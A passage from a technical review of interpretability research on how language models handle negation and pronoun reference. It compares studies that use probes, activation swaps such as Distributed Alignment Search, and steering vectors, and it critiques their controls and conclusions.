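In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation of the failures. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, for example "What is not the capital of Spain?", and let eight models answer in free text. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version in 37.4% (Gemma 3-27B) to 71.1% (Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct) of cases. The rate was 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.0% for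 GPT-5.6 Luna. Models repeated answers more often when they had been more confident in the original answer.

Some of these repetitions may not be failures to process negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but they told the filtering model not to reject questions for sounding unnatural.

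When Gemma 3-12B succeeds in giving a new answer, the effect of "not" travels mainly through the words that name the type of answer, such as "the capital of", to the last token of the prompt. The change it produces there is similar across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change. Subtracting that mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

After this point, the model's computation changes in three ways. Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which promotes cities in general. Certain neurons in the feedforward blocks promote particular candidates, such as "Paris", and tend to promote the same ones regardless of the original answer. This helps explain why models repeat the original answer more often when it is also the answer they most favor under negation.

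The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are smaller. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the answer. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the suppression is active but too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer.

Yoon and colleagues' attempts to repair the failures suggest that weak suppression is only part of the problem. Removing everything the selected heads took from words like "Spain" changed 5.1% of the repeated answers, while doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons changed 41.4%. The small effect of the first intervention does not rule out retrieval as a cause, because other heads may still retrieve "Madrid". The second intervention does not isolate the promotion of alternatives, because the researchers chose neurons that widen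 the gap between the new answer's score and the old one's, and these neurons may do so partly by lowering the old answer's score.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| What "not" excludes | A class of things | One particular answer |
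| Models | Six base models of about 7 billion parameters | Six open instruction-tuned models and two closed ones |
| Response | Choice between two given words | Free text |
| Failure rate | 42 to 55% of negated prompts | 37 to 71% of questions answered correctly without negation |
| Explanation | Late attention outweighs the negation | The correction is too weak |

The results are compatible. A model fails when its support for the original answer exceeds the correction, so an experimenter can reverse the failure by reducing the support, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by increasing the correction, which worked best for Yoon and colleagues. The two explanations may involve some of the same heads, because a shortcut head that promotes "frog" resembles a retrieval head whose output negation has failed to reduce. Neither study tested this, and the failure rates can't be used to decide it because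 they come from different prompts, models and scoring methods.

The two papers differ on what the model promotes instead. According to Zhou and colleagues, it depends on what the prompt excludes, as with "solid" for "not a gas". The neurons that Yoon and colleagues found promote mostly the same cities whichever city the prompt excludes. The prompts could explain this difference, because things that are not gases have something in common, while the cities that are not the capital of Spain share only that exclusion. Running both analyses on both sets of prompts would show whether the models use two mechanisms.

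*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) covers an older and smaller model and adds little to this comparison. Al Mofael and colleagues built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and measured how much less likely a target word became after negation. A few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small influenced this score most. They count a drop in the target's probability as a failure, which is hard to justify if the target is the true completion. For example, "France" should become less likely when "Paris is the capital of" changes to "Paris is not the capital of". Disabling eight of the heads also had the opposite effect on an outside benchmark, lowering the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755. The study provides some evidence that middle layers matter, but it doesn't show what they do.

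### Reversing an entailment

In MoNLI, the plants-and-flowers benchmark of Geiger and colleagues, "not" reverses the relation between two sentences. Geiger and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on standard inference data. All four missed this reversal and scored below chance on the negated items.

| Model | Items without "not" | Items with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 64.6% | 22.9% |
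| Recurrent network | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| Recurrent network that aligns the two sentences | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT had the highest accuracy of the models without negation and the lowest with it. Its two accuracies add up to almost 100%, as expected of a model that ignores "not", whereas Llama's in the amphibian experiment add up to 146%. Even so, "not" may have shifted BERT's margins towards the right label by too little to change its answers. Accuracy cannot show such a shift, but a sensitivity measure could have.

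Fine-tuning on negated items fixed the problem, and it worked at least as well without earlier training on standard inference data (96.7%). BERT without pretraining on text reached only 62.3%. Pretraining had therefore supplied most of the information about words that the model needed, and fine-tuning trained it to combine that information with negation.

The interchange interventions test whether the fine-tuned model computes the word relation as a separate step. For example, "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". The intervention replaces one vector inside BERT for this example with the vector from an item in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". The change from "pugs" to "dogs" goes from specific to general, the opposite of "plants" to "flowers". If the vector encodes the word relation, the label should change to "neutral". A vector from an item with the same relation should not change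 the label.

A group of items passes only if this prediction holds for every pair within it. The four groups that passed have 245 members, about 9% of the benchmark, and the largest covers only 13 of the benchmark's 69 more specific words. Geiger and colleagues ruled out chance by comparing these groups with swaps that set the label at random. This baseline is easy to beat, because swaps involving similar words may have similar effects for reasons unrelated to an abstract word relation.

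In a partial search of all 36 places, the interventions worked best at the exchanged word in the second sentence. Probes alone would have suggested BERT's classification token instead. There, the word relation was clearly decodable in layers 3 and 4 while the final label was not, as if the model were storing the relation for later use.

### When polarity should count

The two sentences in a MoNLI item always concern the same situation, but in ordinary inference a negation matters only if it applies to the event the claim is about. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested current models on this without fine-tuning them. Their prompts state one or three events, then a claim, and ask for T (true), F (false) or U (unknown). Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" is unknown.

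Let the polarity *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Let *m* be 1 if the event and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the model computes

r = m × p(event) × p(claim)

and answers T if *r* is +1, F if it is −1, and U if it is 0. The product of the two polarities says whether they agree, and *m* works as a gate that lets this agreement count only for a matching event.

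Three of seven models solved all parts of the task with more than 85% accuracy, and Doan and colleagues analyzed two of them, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Both relied on the matching event. Adding or removing "did not" in that event moved Qwen's margin between T and F by 14.3 on average, compared with 0.4 for an unrelated event. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered T almost every time, but its margin still moved in the right direction in 75.5% of cases when the matching event changed polarity, so part of its failure may again be due to where the threshold falls.

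For the interchange interventions, Doan and colleagues learned a separate 64-dimensional subspace for each variable and swapped only that part of the activations. A subspace could produce the expected answer while carrying something else, such as the other prompt's answer, so they added control cases in which the expected result depends on what the subspace carries. For example, reversing both polarities in the other prompt leaves their agreement unchanged, so copying the agreement should preserve the answer, while copying only the claim's polarity should reverse it. The table gives the success rate on the worst of these controls for each variable.

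| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer position | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the event | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Agreement | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Match | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |

The separate polarities are clearest at the end of the claim and much less clear at the answer position, where their agreement remains clear. This would be expected if the models first compare the polarities and then use only the result. But for matching events, agreement always coincides with the choice between T and F, so Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two apart. The near-perfect scores may therefore come partly from copying the answer.

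To test the gate, they started from prompts with no matching event, where the answer is U, and copied in "match" from one prompt and agreement from another. Qwen then gave the predicted T in 98.5% of cases and the predicted F in 92.3%. Copying only one of the two succeeded in at most 2.8% of cases. For Phi-4 Mini, the rates were 92.3% and 62.8% with both copied, and at most 12.5% with only one.

The agreement in this test came from prompts without a matching event, which is a problem given the results of another experiment. When Doan and colleagues copied agreement from such prompts into prompts with a match, the answer reversed in more than 99% of cases where the agreement differed, as it should have. Where the agreement was the same, the answer should not have changed, but it stayed the same in at most 13.5% of cases. The copied part thus reversed the answer almost regardless of the agreement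 it was supposed to carry. The training procedure may be responsible, because agreement always differed when it was copied from a prompt without a match into one with a match, so reversal was always the right response. The joint test does support an interaction between the two subspaces, but it does not show that the models compute agreement for events that don't match, and Doan and colleagues leave this open.

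The subspace for agreement also worked with other forms of negation, including "failed to", which contains no negative word. On natural sentences from MultiNLI, Phi-4 Mini was right only 54.8% of the time, but swapping agreement at the answer position moved its preference between T and F as predicted in about 84% of cases. When U was also a possible answer, the predicted answer ranked first in only 60 to 65% of cases, so comparing 84% with 54.8% overstates the gap between internal information and behavior.

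### Outweighed or unread

A probe and a set of wrong answers cannot show whether no later component reads a signal or other components outweigh it. In Llama, a classifier detects "not" at the word "amphibian" almost perfectly, yet the model gets half of the negated prompts wrong. Two results show that later components do read this signal. Δ moves in the right direction in almost every pair, and accuracy falls sharply when the signal's route through the middle layers is blocked. Switching off the late attention corrects a third of the errors without adding information to the model, so in those cases the model must already have had the information needed to answer correctly.

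Phrase boundaries in BERT and monotonicity in Rozanova and colleagues' entailment models may still be information that the models encode but don't use, at least in the last layer. However, incomplete erasure could explain both results.

The distinction affects which methods can correct the answers. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to imitate an exaggerated version of the shift that negation already caused in its logits. If the model had not used the negation signal, there would have been no shift to exaggerate. The researchers required an alternative answer to lead by a larger margin when the original answer was more confident. On held-out questions from the training benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five benchmarks, it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and the model's average score on general tests hardly changed.

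## Experiments on the components that track who a pronoun refers to

Researchers probed language models for coreference information before they could test whether the models used it. In edge probing, a probe receives the vectors for two stretches of text, such as "the manager" and "himself", and predicts the relation between them. According to the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), vectors from ELMo and BERT improved on plain word vectors more in syntactic tasks than in semantic ones. Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) probed recurrent networks and transformers in *Probing for referential information in language models*.

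*What can Neural Referential Form Selectors Learn?* (2021) applies eight probing tasks to networks that select how a text should refer to someone, such as by name or pronoun. Probes for referential status did well, but according to the paper, a good score may partly reflect what the probe itself learned. Testing whether a model uses this information requires a task in which the model has to choose the pronoun.

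### One more person in the story

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) built such a task in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. Their dataset, RUFF, has more than five million very short stories about one or two people, covering 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns (he, she, singular they and xe). In one story, a technician thinks that "they" have been having a bad day, and then a customer feels energetic because "she" has slept deeply. The last sentence is "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", and the right answer is "they".

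*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one sentence about a second person lowered accuracy by 34% in the original tests, although people make almost no errors on such stories. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues also tested ten newer models, having each choose between "he", "she" and "they", so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Adding the second person lowered the models' accuracy by between 8 and 42 percentage points. The table shows six of these models, with accuracy for each correct pronoun in the last three columns.

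| Model | One person | Two people | Two people, "he" | Two people, "she" | Two people, "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |

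Part of the failure looks like a general preference for one pronoun. Llama 3.1 8B is almost always right when the answer is "they" and usually wrong otherwise, while OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B do best on "he". Subtracting a constant from the favored pronoun's logit might therefore correct many answers, as a new threshold did for the model that answered YES to everything. Trinley and colleagues do not report testing this.

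### Three ways to choose a pronoun

Trinley and colleagues consider three mechanisms that could produce a model's answer:

- Binding: the model stores the technician together with the pronoun from the first sentence, and retrieves "they".
- Recency: the model repeats the last pronoun in the text, which is the customer's "she".
- Stereotype: the model ignores the story and chooses the pronoun it associates with technicians, which for most of the tested models is "he".

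To tell the three mechanisms apart, the researchers built three datasets of 14,400 items. Each item pairs a base prompt, which the model has to answer, with a source prompt, from which the researchers copied activations. In every source prompt, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Binding | Recency | Stereotype | Mechanism it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
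| GR | she | she | **he** | Stereotype |
| GS | he | **she** | he | Recency |
| RS | **she** | he | he | Binding |

The answer for an RS item should become "she" if the copied activations carry only the technician's binding, and "he" if they carry information about recency or stereotype.

### Distributed Alignment Search

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for the part of an activation vector that carries just one kind of information, such as the binding:

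1. Run the model on the base and the source, and store their activations *h*_b and *h*_s at a chosen layer and token.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix *R*. Each new coordinate is then a mixture of many of the old ones.
3. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's and leave the rest alone.
4. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers compute an answer.
5. Compare this answer with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjust *R* by gradient descent to make the predicted answer likelier. The model's own weights stay fixed.

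If the matrix *S* selects the coordinates to swap and *K* keeps the others, the new activation vector is

h′ = R⁻¹(K R h_b + S R h_s)

For a single direction *v* of length 1, this becomes

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

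A small network shows why the rotation matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying the first input from source to base should give (1, 1) and the output "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". Rotating (h₁, h₂) by −20 degrees makes the first coordinate equal the first input. Swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 = 0.08, so the network outputs "true".

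Even a perfect score does not establish what a subspace contains. In the BERT model fine-tuned on the plants-and-flowers items, DAS found separate subspaces for negation and for the relation between the exchanged words, and scored 100% on the training pairs. But the relation subspace could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. At that layer, BERT may have been storing the two words without having computed their relation yet.

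### Swapping the three mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues trained subspaces for six models. The table gives each mechanism's score on the dataset that isolates it.

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
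| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Across all combinations of mechanism, dataset and model, scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.00, and no mechanism was consistently the strongest. Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three are causally active in every model.

Qwen's results suggest a more cautious reading. Its nine scores all lie between 0.82 and 1.00, including those for mechanisms that predict different pronouns from the same source prompt. On the GR data, intervening on one subspace gave the answer predicted by binding in 92% of cases, and intervening on another gave the stereotypical answer in 95%. Evidently, DAS can steer this model to either answer by changing a single subspace, but that doesn't establish how much the model relies on that subspace when nobody intervenes.

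The stereotype scores are also hard to interpret. In the printed examples, the base and source mention the same occupation, so copying the stereotype should not change anything. An answer of "he" counts as a success even if the model was already giving it. In OLMo 2 1B, "he" is the stereotypical pronoun for all 60 occupations, including nurse and secretary, so a stereotype about occupations cannot be distinguished from a constant preference for "he".

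Trinley and colleagues next froze one subspace per mechanism and tested it on all three datasets. The recency subspace behaved differently from the other two. In Gemma it scored 0.99 on the GS data, which isolate recency, and 0.00 on the GR data. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to score high or low together, for example 0.80 and 0.82 on the GR data in OLMo 2 13B. The researchers therefore describe them as one overlapping subspace, but they base this on the similar scores, not on a measured angle between directions. The binding subspace never had the highest score on the RS data, which the researchers built to isolate binding, so the evidence that it carries binding specifically is weak.

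### A mixture of three mechanisms

If several mechanisms are active at once, the answer depends on how they combine. For this question Trinley and colleagues used all ten models and swapped entire activation vectors, without a learned rotation. They then fitted a formula to the models' probabilities for the three pronouns after these swaps. Let *g*, *r* and *s* be the pronouns predicted by binding, recency and stereotype. The score of a pronoun *a* is

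score(a) = w_G [a = g] + w_R(r) [a = r] + w_S(s) [a = s]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 2 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1 for stereotype. In the story with the technician and the customer, "they" scores 2, "she" 1.5 and "he" 1, so the answer is correct. Now change the customer's pronoun to "he". Recency and stereotype both support "he", which scores 2.5 and wins. The binding is exactly as strong as before, but the answer is wrong.

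The fitted formula matched the ten models' probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, which Trinley and colleagues present as predicting 91 to 99.5% of model behavior. This similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions, so it is not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. It can be high even when the formula and the model favor different pronouns, as long as neither favors one strongly. For example, if the formula gives "he" 45% and "she" 55% while the model does the reverse, the similarity is above 0.99.

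Binding also contributed little to the fit. Leaving it out worsened the fit by at most 0.024, in Gemma 2 27B, and improved it by 0.022 in OLMo 2 13B. This may be partly because binding has a single weight in the formula, whereas recency and stereotype have one for each pronoun and can absorb a model's general preferences. Still, the mixture does not strongly support the idea that binding is an important influence in these models.

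### Attention heads that copy pronouns

Experiments on attention heads give better evidence for binding. Trinley and colleagues searched for heads that retrieve a pronoun along with the person it belongs to, then disabled them on 50 new stories in which the customer's pronoun came last. In OLMo 2 1B, disabling 11 of these heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling 29 heads reduced accuracy from 88% to 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by only 4 points, no more than when random heads were disabled.

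These heads clearly help to produce correct answers despite the influence of the most recent pronoun. It is less clear whether they retrieve a binding or a stereotype, because the technician in the printed example is "he", which both mechanisms predict. Trinley and colleagues believe that both mechanisms use these heads.

Recency seems to depend on many heads with small effects. OLMo 2 1B lost 36 points only after Trinley and colleagues disabled 72 of them, and it lost 22 points when they disabled 72 random heads. But in Qwen2.5 7B, disabling one supposed recency head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. They interpret this as evidence that the two pronouns compete, so the model chooses the correct one once the other is removed. However, in the example they print for this test, the correct pronoun is also the most recent one, so a head that repeats it should have been helping. The gain needs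 another explanation, or a clearer account of how they scored the answers.

If competition explains some of the errors, "encoded but unused" describes them too coarsely. The correct information would be present and would affect the model's scores, but another mechanism would outweigh it, as happens on the negated prompts.

### The dispute about learned subspaces

The argument from swaps assumes that a successful swap reveals something the unmodified model relies on. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this assumption can fail. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

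hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, called dormant, is connected but always zero. Only the third carries the signal to the output. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping activations along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input exactly, but the swap uses a route that the network never uses on its own. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected unit, and the swap moves it into the dormant one.

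Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to continue a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct name is "Mary", and one feature GPT-2 uses to find it is which name came first. They used DAS to learn one direction for this feature in a feedforward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how far the swap along each direction moved the margin between the two names, as a share of its original size, and how often the answer changed.

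| What they swapped | Shift in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

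Swapping a single direction in the feedforward block moved the margin by almost half, while swapping the entire block slightly favored the original answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues call the first result an interpretability illusion and expect similar directions in most feedforward blocks between two communicating components. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

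In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that the check also rules out directions that everyone agrees are genuine. In the three-unit network, the third unit does carry the signal, but its direction also has a component that doesn't affect the output, because increasing h₃ by 2 and reducing h₂ by 1 cancel out. Without that component, a swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the check would classify the true explanation as an illusion. They argue that activations in real networks will usually vary in directions that don't affect later components, and that this is a fact about the geometry of the activations.

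Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that their own studies routinely reach much higher scores, such as 85%. The shift in the margin can also be misleading, since halving a tiny preference counts as a 50% shift even though the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome using a direction trained on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that any method trained this way can learn to return the source's answer and nothing more.

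When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 Small experiment, they obtained nearly the same scores, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward block. The two groups disagree mainly about what the result means. The block may contain two signals that normally cancel, which the swap separates. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out and that they have no definition of a true explanation to judge it by, but they think it more likely that the block plays no part in the task. The result with random weights supports their view, because a direction that also works in an untrained block is weak evidence of what training put there. Wu and colleagues' reply does establish that having a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss a direction.

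### Controls for the pronoun experiments

Makelov and colleagues recommend learning subspaces in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the swap at that token, and checking them with other experiments. Trinley and colleagues intervened in the residual stream, and their scores are far above 4%, so this particular illusion is not the main worry.

A more serious concern is that DAS may be powerful enough to make a model give almost any answer. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with other methods on 29 linguistic tasks in Pythia models, swapping activations along one direction at a time. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, DAS shifted the log odds between the two answers by 9.95 on average, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe's direction and 0.01 for a random direction. They then adapted Hewitt and Liang's random-label control to test how well each method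 could make the model produce arbitrary answers. After they adjusted for this ability, the probe's direction scored higher than DAS (3.79 against 2.48), as it did in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

The probe's result also qualifies Xun's finding that pushes along a probe's direction in Pythia models mostly had no more effect than random pushes. A swap moves the activations by as much as they differ between two real inputs, which may be much further than Xun's standard push moved them. The tasks also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

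*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* includes another control, a network with random weights that performs at chance. DAS could not manipulate small random networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Trinley and colleagues report neither control. They held out a fifth of their items for testing, but do not say whether these involved new occupations. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. Without such checks, a score of 0.75 for binding could partly reflect DAS's ability to produce whatever answers it was trained to produce.

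### No direct comparison of probe and answer

Trinley and colleagues train no probe, and all the studies of pronoun fidelity they cite measure only behavior. Villuri and colleagues directly compared a probe with the model's answers on the same items for entailment, but the evidence on pronoun fidelity includes no such comparison. It therefore does not show whether the right pronoun is decodable in the stories that a model gets wrong.

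RUFF would suit such a comparison. A probe could predict the technician's pronoun from the activations at the blank, with whole occupations held out of its training. The stories should come in pairs that swap the technician's and the customer's pronouns. Both versions then contain the same words, so a probe that only detects which pronouns occur cannot tell them apart. The baseline should be the model's own three logits with a fitted constant added to each, because Llama 3.1 8B's preference for "they" may hide a correct ranking. The comparison should also include models trained to reason step by step. Trinley and colleagues left these out, and note that such models make different patterns of mistakes on this task. Correct answers would need the same scrutiny as wrong ones, because models can solve Winograd schemas without a general ability to resolve pronouns.

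## Correct answers without a decodable feature

When a model answers correctly but a probe can't decode the relevant feature, there are three possible explanations. The activations may encode the feature in a form the probe can't read, such as a nonlinear code. The model may reach the answer without using the feature. Or the model may compute the feature after the probed layer, or represent it at token positions that weren't probed.

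If a model's forced choices are all correct, its final state must contain the answer. It remains open whether the answer can be decoded from earlier layers or with weights other than the model's own output weights, and whether an intermediate feature, such as which person a pronoun refers to, can be decoded.

### Steering towards answers that the logit lens misses

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions in activation space that make a model perform a task. To build one for capital cities, Nadaf ran a model on 15 prompts that each began with five worked examples, then on the same prompts without the examples. The function vector *v* is the difference between the average activations at the last token:

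v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

Nadaf then ran a bare prompt, added the vector v, scaled by α, to the activation h at one layer (h′ = h + αv), and let the remaining layers compute an answer.

The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses and first letters, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task has eight wordings, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Applying the vector from each wording to the other seven gave 4,032 pairs of wordings across tasks and models. The vectors transferred well. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right capital 66.5% of the time on the wording the vector came from and 63.2% on the others.

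Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens showed no answer. The lens passed if, at some layer, the right token was among the ten most likely in more than 10% of cases, and steering passed if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both passed in 58, only the lens passed in three, and only steering passed in ten.

Perhaps the middle layers hold the answer in a different format from the last one. A tuned lens corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. Nadaf's version could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates. It closed only one of 14 gaps, where the share of right tokens in the top ten rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. (The paper counts ten gaps in its main comparison and 14 here, and does not reconcile the two.)

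### Ten gaps and a stronger probe

In the same paper, Nadaf also trained a two-layer neural network as a probe, with Hewitt and Liang's random-label control. A gap counted as closed if the probe had the right token in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 points. The probe closed five of the ten gaps. The five that remained, out of 72 combinations, are the last five rows of the table, which gives steered accuracy for the best of the eight wordings.

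| Model and task | Right answers, unsteered | Right answers, steered | Logit lens | Probe | Probe, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capitals | 8% | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama base, categories | 4% | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama instruct, first letters | 27% | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma instruct, first letters | 41% | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
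| Mistral instruct, capitals | 2% | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama base, first letters | 17% | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama base, colors | 3% | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma instruct, colors | 6% | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral instruct, colors | 2% | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral instruct, synonyms | 9% | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Nadaf concludes that the models encode the answer nonlinearly in the five closed cases. But Nadaf never trained an ordinary linear probe, so the answer may be linearly readable along directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't use.

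The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the answer is absent. Three involve the colors of objects, and the task has only about eight colors, so a top-ten list can include all of them whatever the object is. The probe also failed to beat its control on colors in Gemma's base model, where the logit lens had the right color in its top ten 73% of the time. On synonyms, the probe scored below 10% in all six models, although the lens exceeded 10% in five. First letters are the only one of these tasks with evidence that the probe works, because it beat its control there in the other five models.

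A larger problem is that all these decoders used activations from unsteered runs. In seven of the ten cases, the unsteered model was right less than 10% of the time, so there was often no correct answer to decode. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to steered runs of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the share of correct colors in the top ten rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. The gap between what can be decoded and what the model answers disappears when the activations come from runs in which it answers correctly.

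In Llama's base model, the lens showed the right capital in at most 7.8% of cases, even after steering. The scoring may explain this, because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to show it as the next token. For first letters, the five-token rule is so lenient that repeating the whole word would presumably count as correct.

The results support Nadaf's view that a function vector specifies a task rather than an answer. Nadaf passed the vectors through the unembedding matrix and found that, averaged over each model's tasks, at most 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct outputs. The vector seems to carry something like "give the capital", while the prompt supplies the country and later layers combine the two. If so, a probe for "Paris" could fail at the layer where steering works best. A linear probe could still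 detect the task, because the average activations with and without examples differ by exactly *v*.

None of the 12 tasks tests entailment or coreference, though naming a word's category resembles the relation between words in the plants-and-flowers items. Success under steering also shows only that the later layers can produce the answer with that intervention, not that they do so on an ordinary prompt.

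### Winograd schemas and ordinary pronouns

A model may also answer correctly without computing the feature a researcher has in mind. In the Winograd schema "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" refers to Jim, but if "comforted" replaces "yelled at", "he" refers to Kevin. Grammar doesn't settle either case, so researchers expected a system that solves such schemas to handle easier pronouns too.

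Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested this expectation on 11 datasets. For ordinary text, they took pronouns from annotated collections of news, conversations, exams and web pages. Each test item contained the sentence with the pronoun, the two sentences before it, the correct candidate and a wrong one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They compared Llama 3.1 70B, given 32 worked examples in its prompt, with Maverick, a system trained specifically for coreference.

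| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Ordinary | 87% | 96% |
| OntoGUM | Ordinary | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo | Ordinary | 88% | 94% |
| ARRAU | Ordinary | 87% | 90% |
| GAP | Ordinary (Wikipedia) | 77% | 88% |
| Original Winograd schemas | Constructed | 82% | 71% |
| Winogrande, items about people | Constructed | 80% | 60% |

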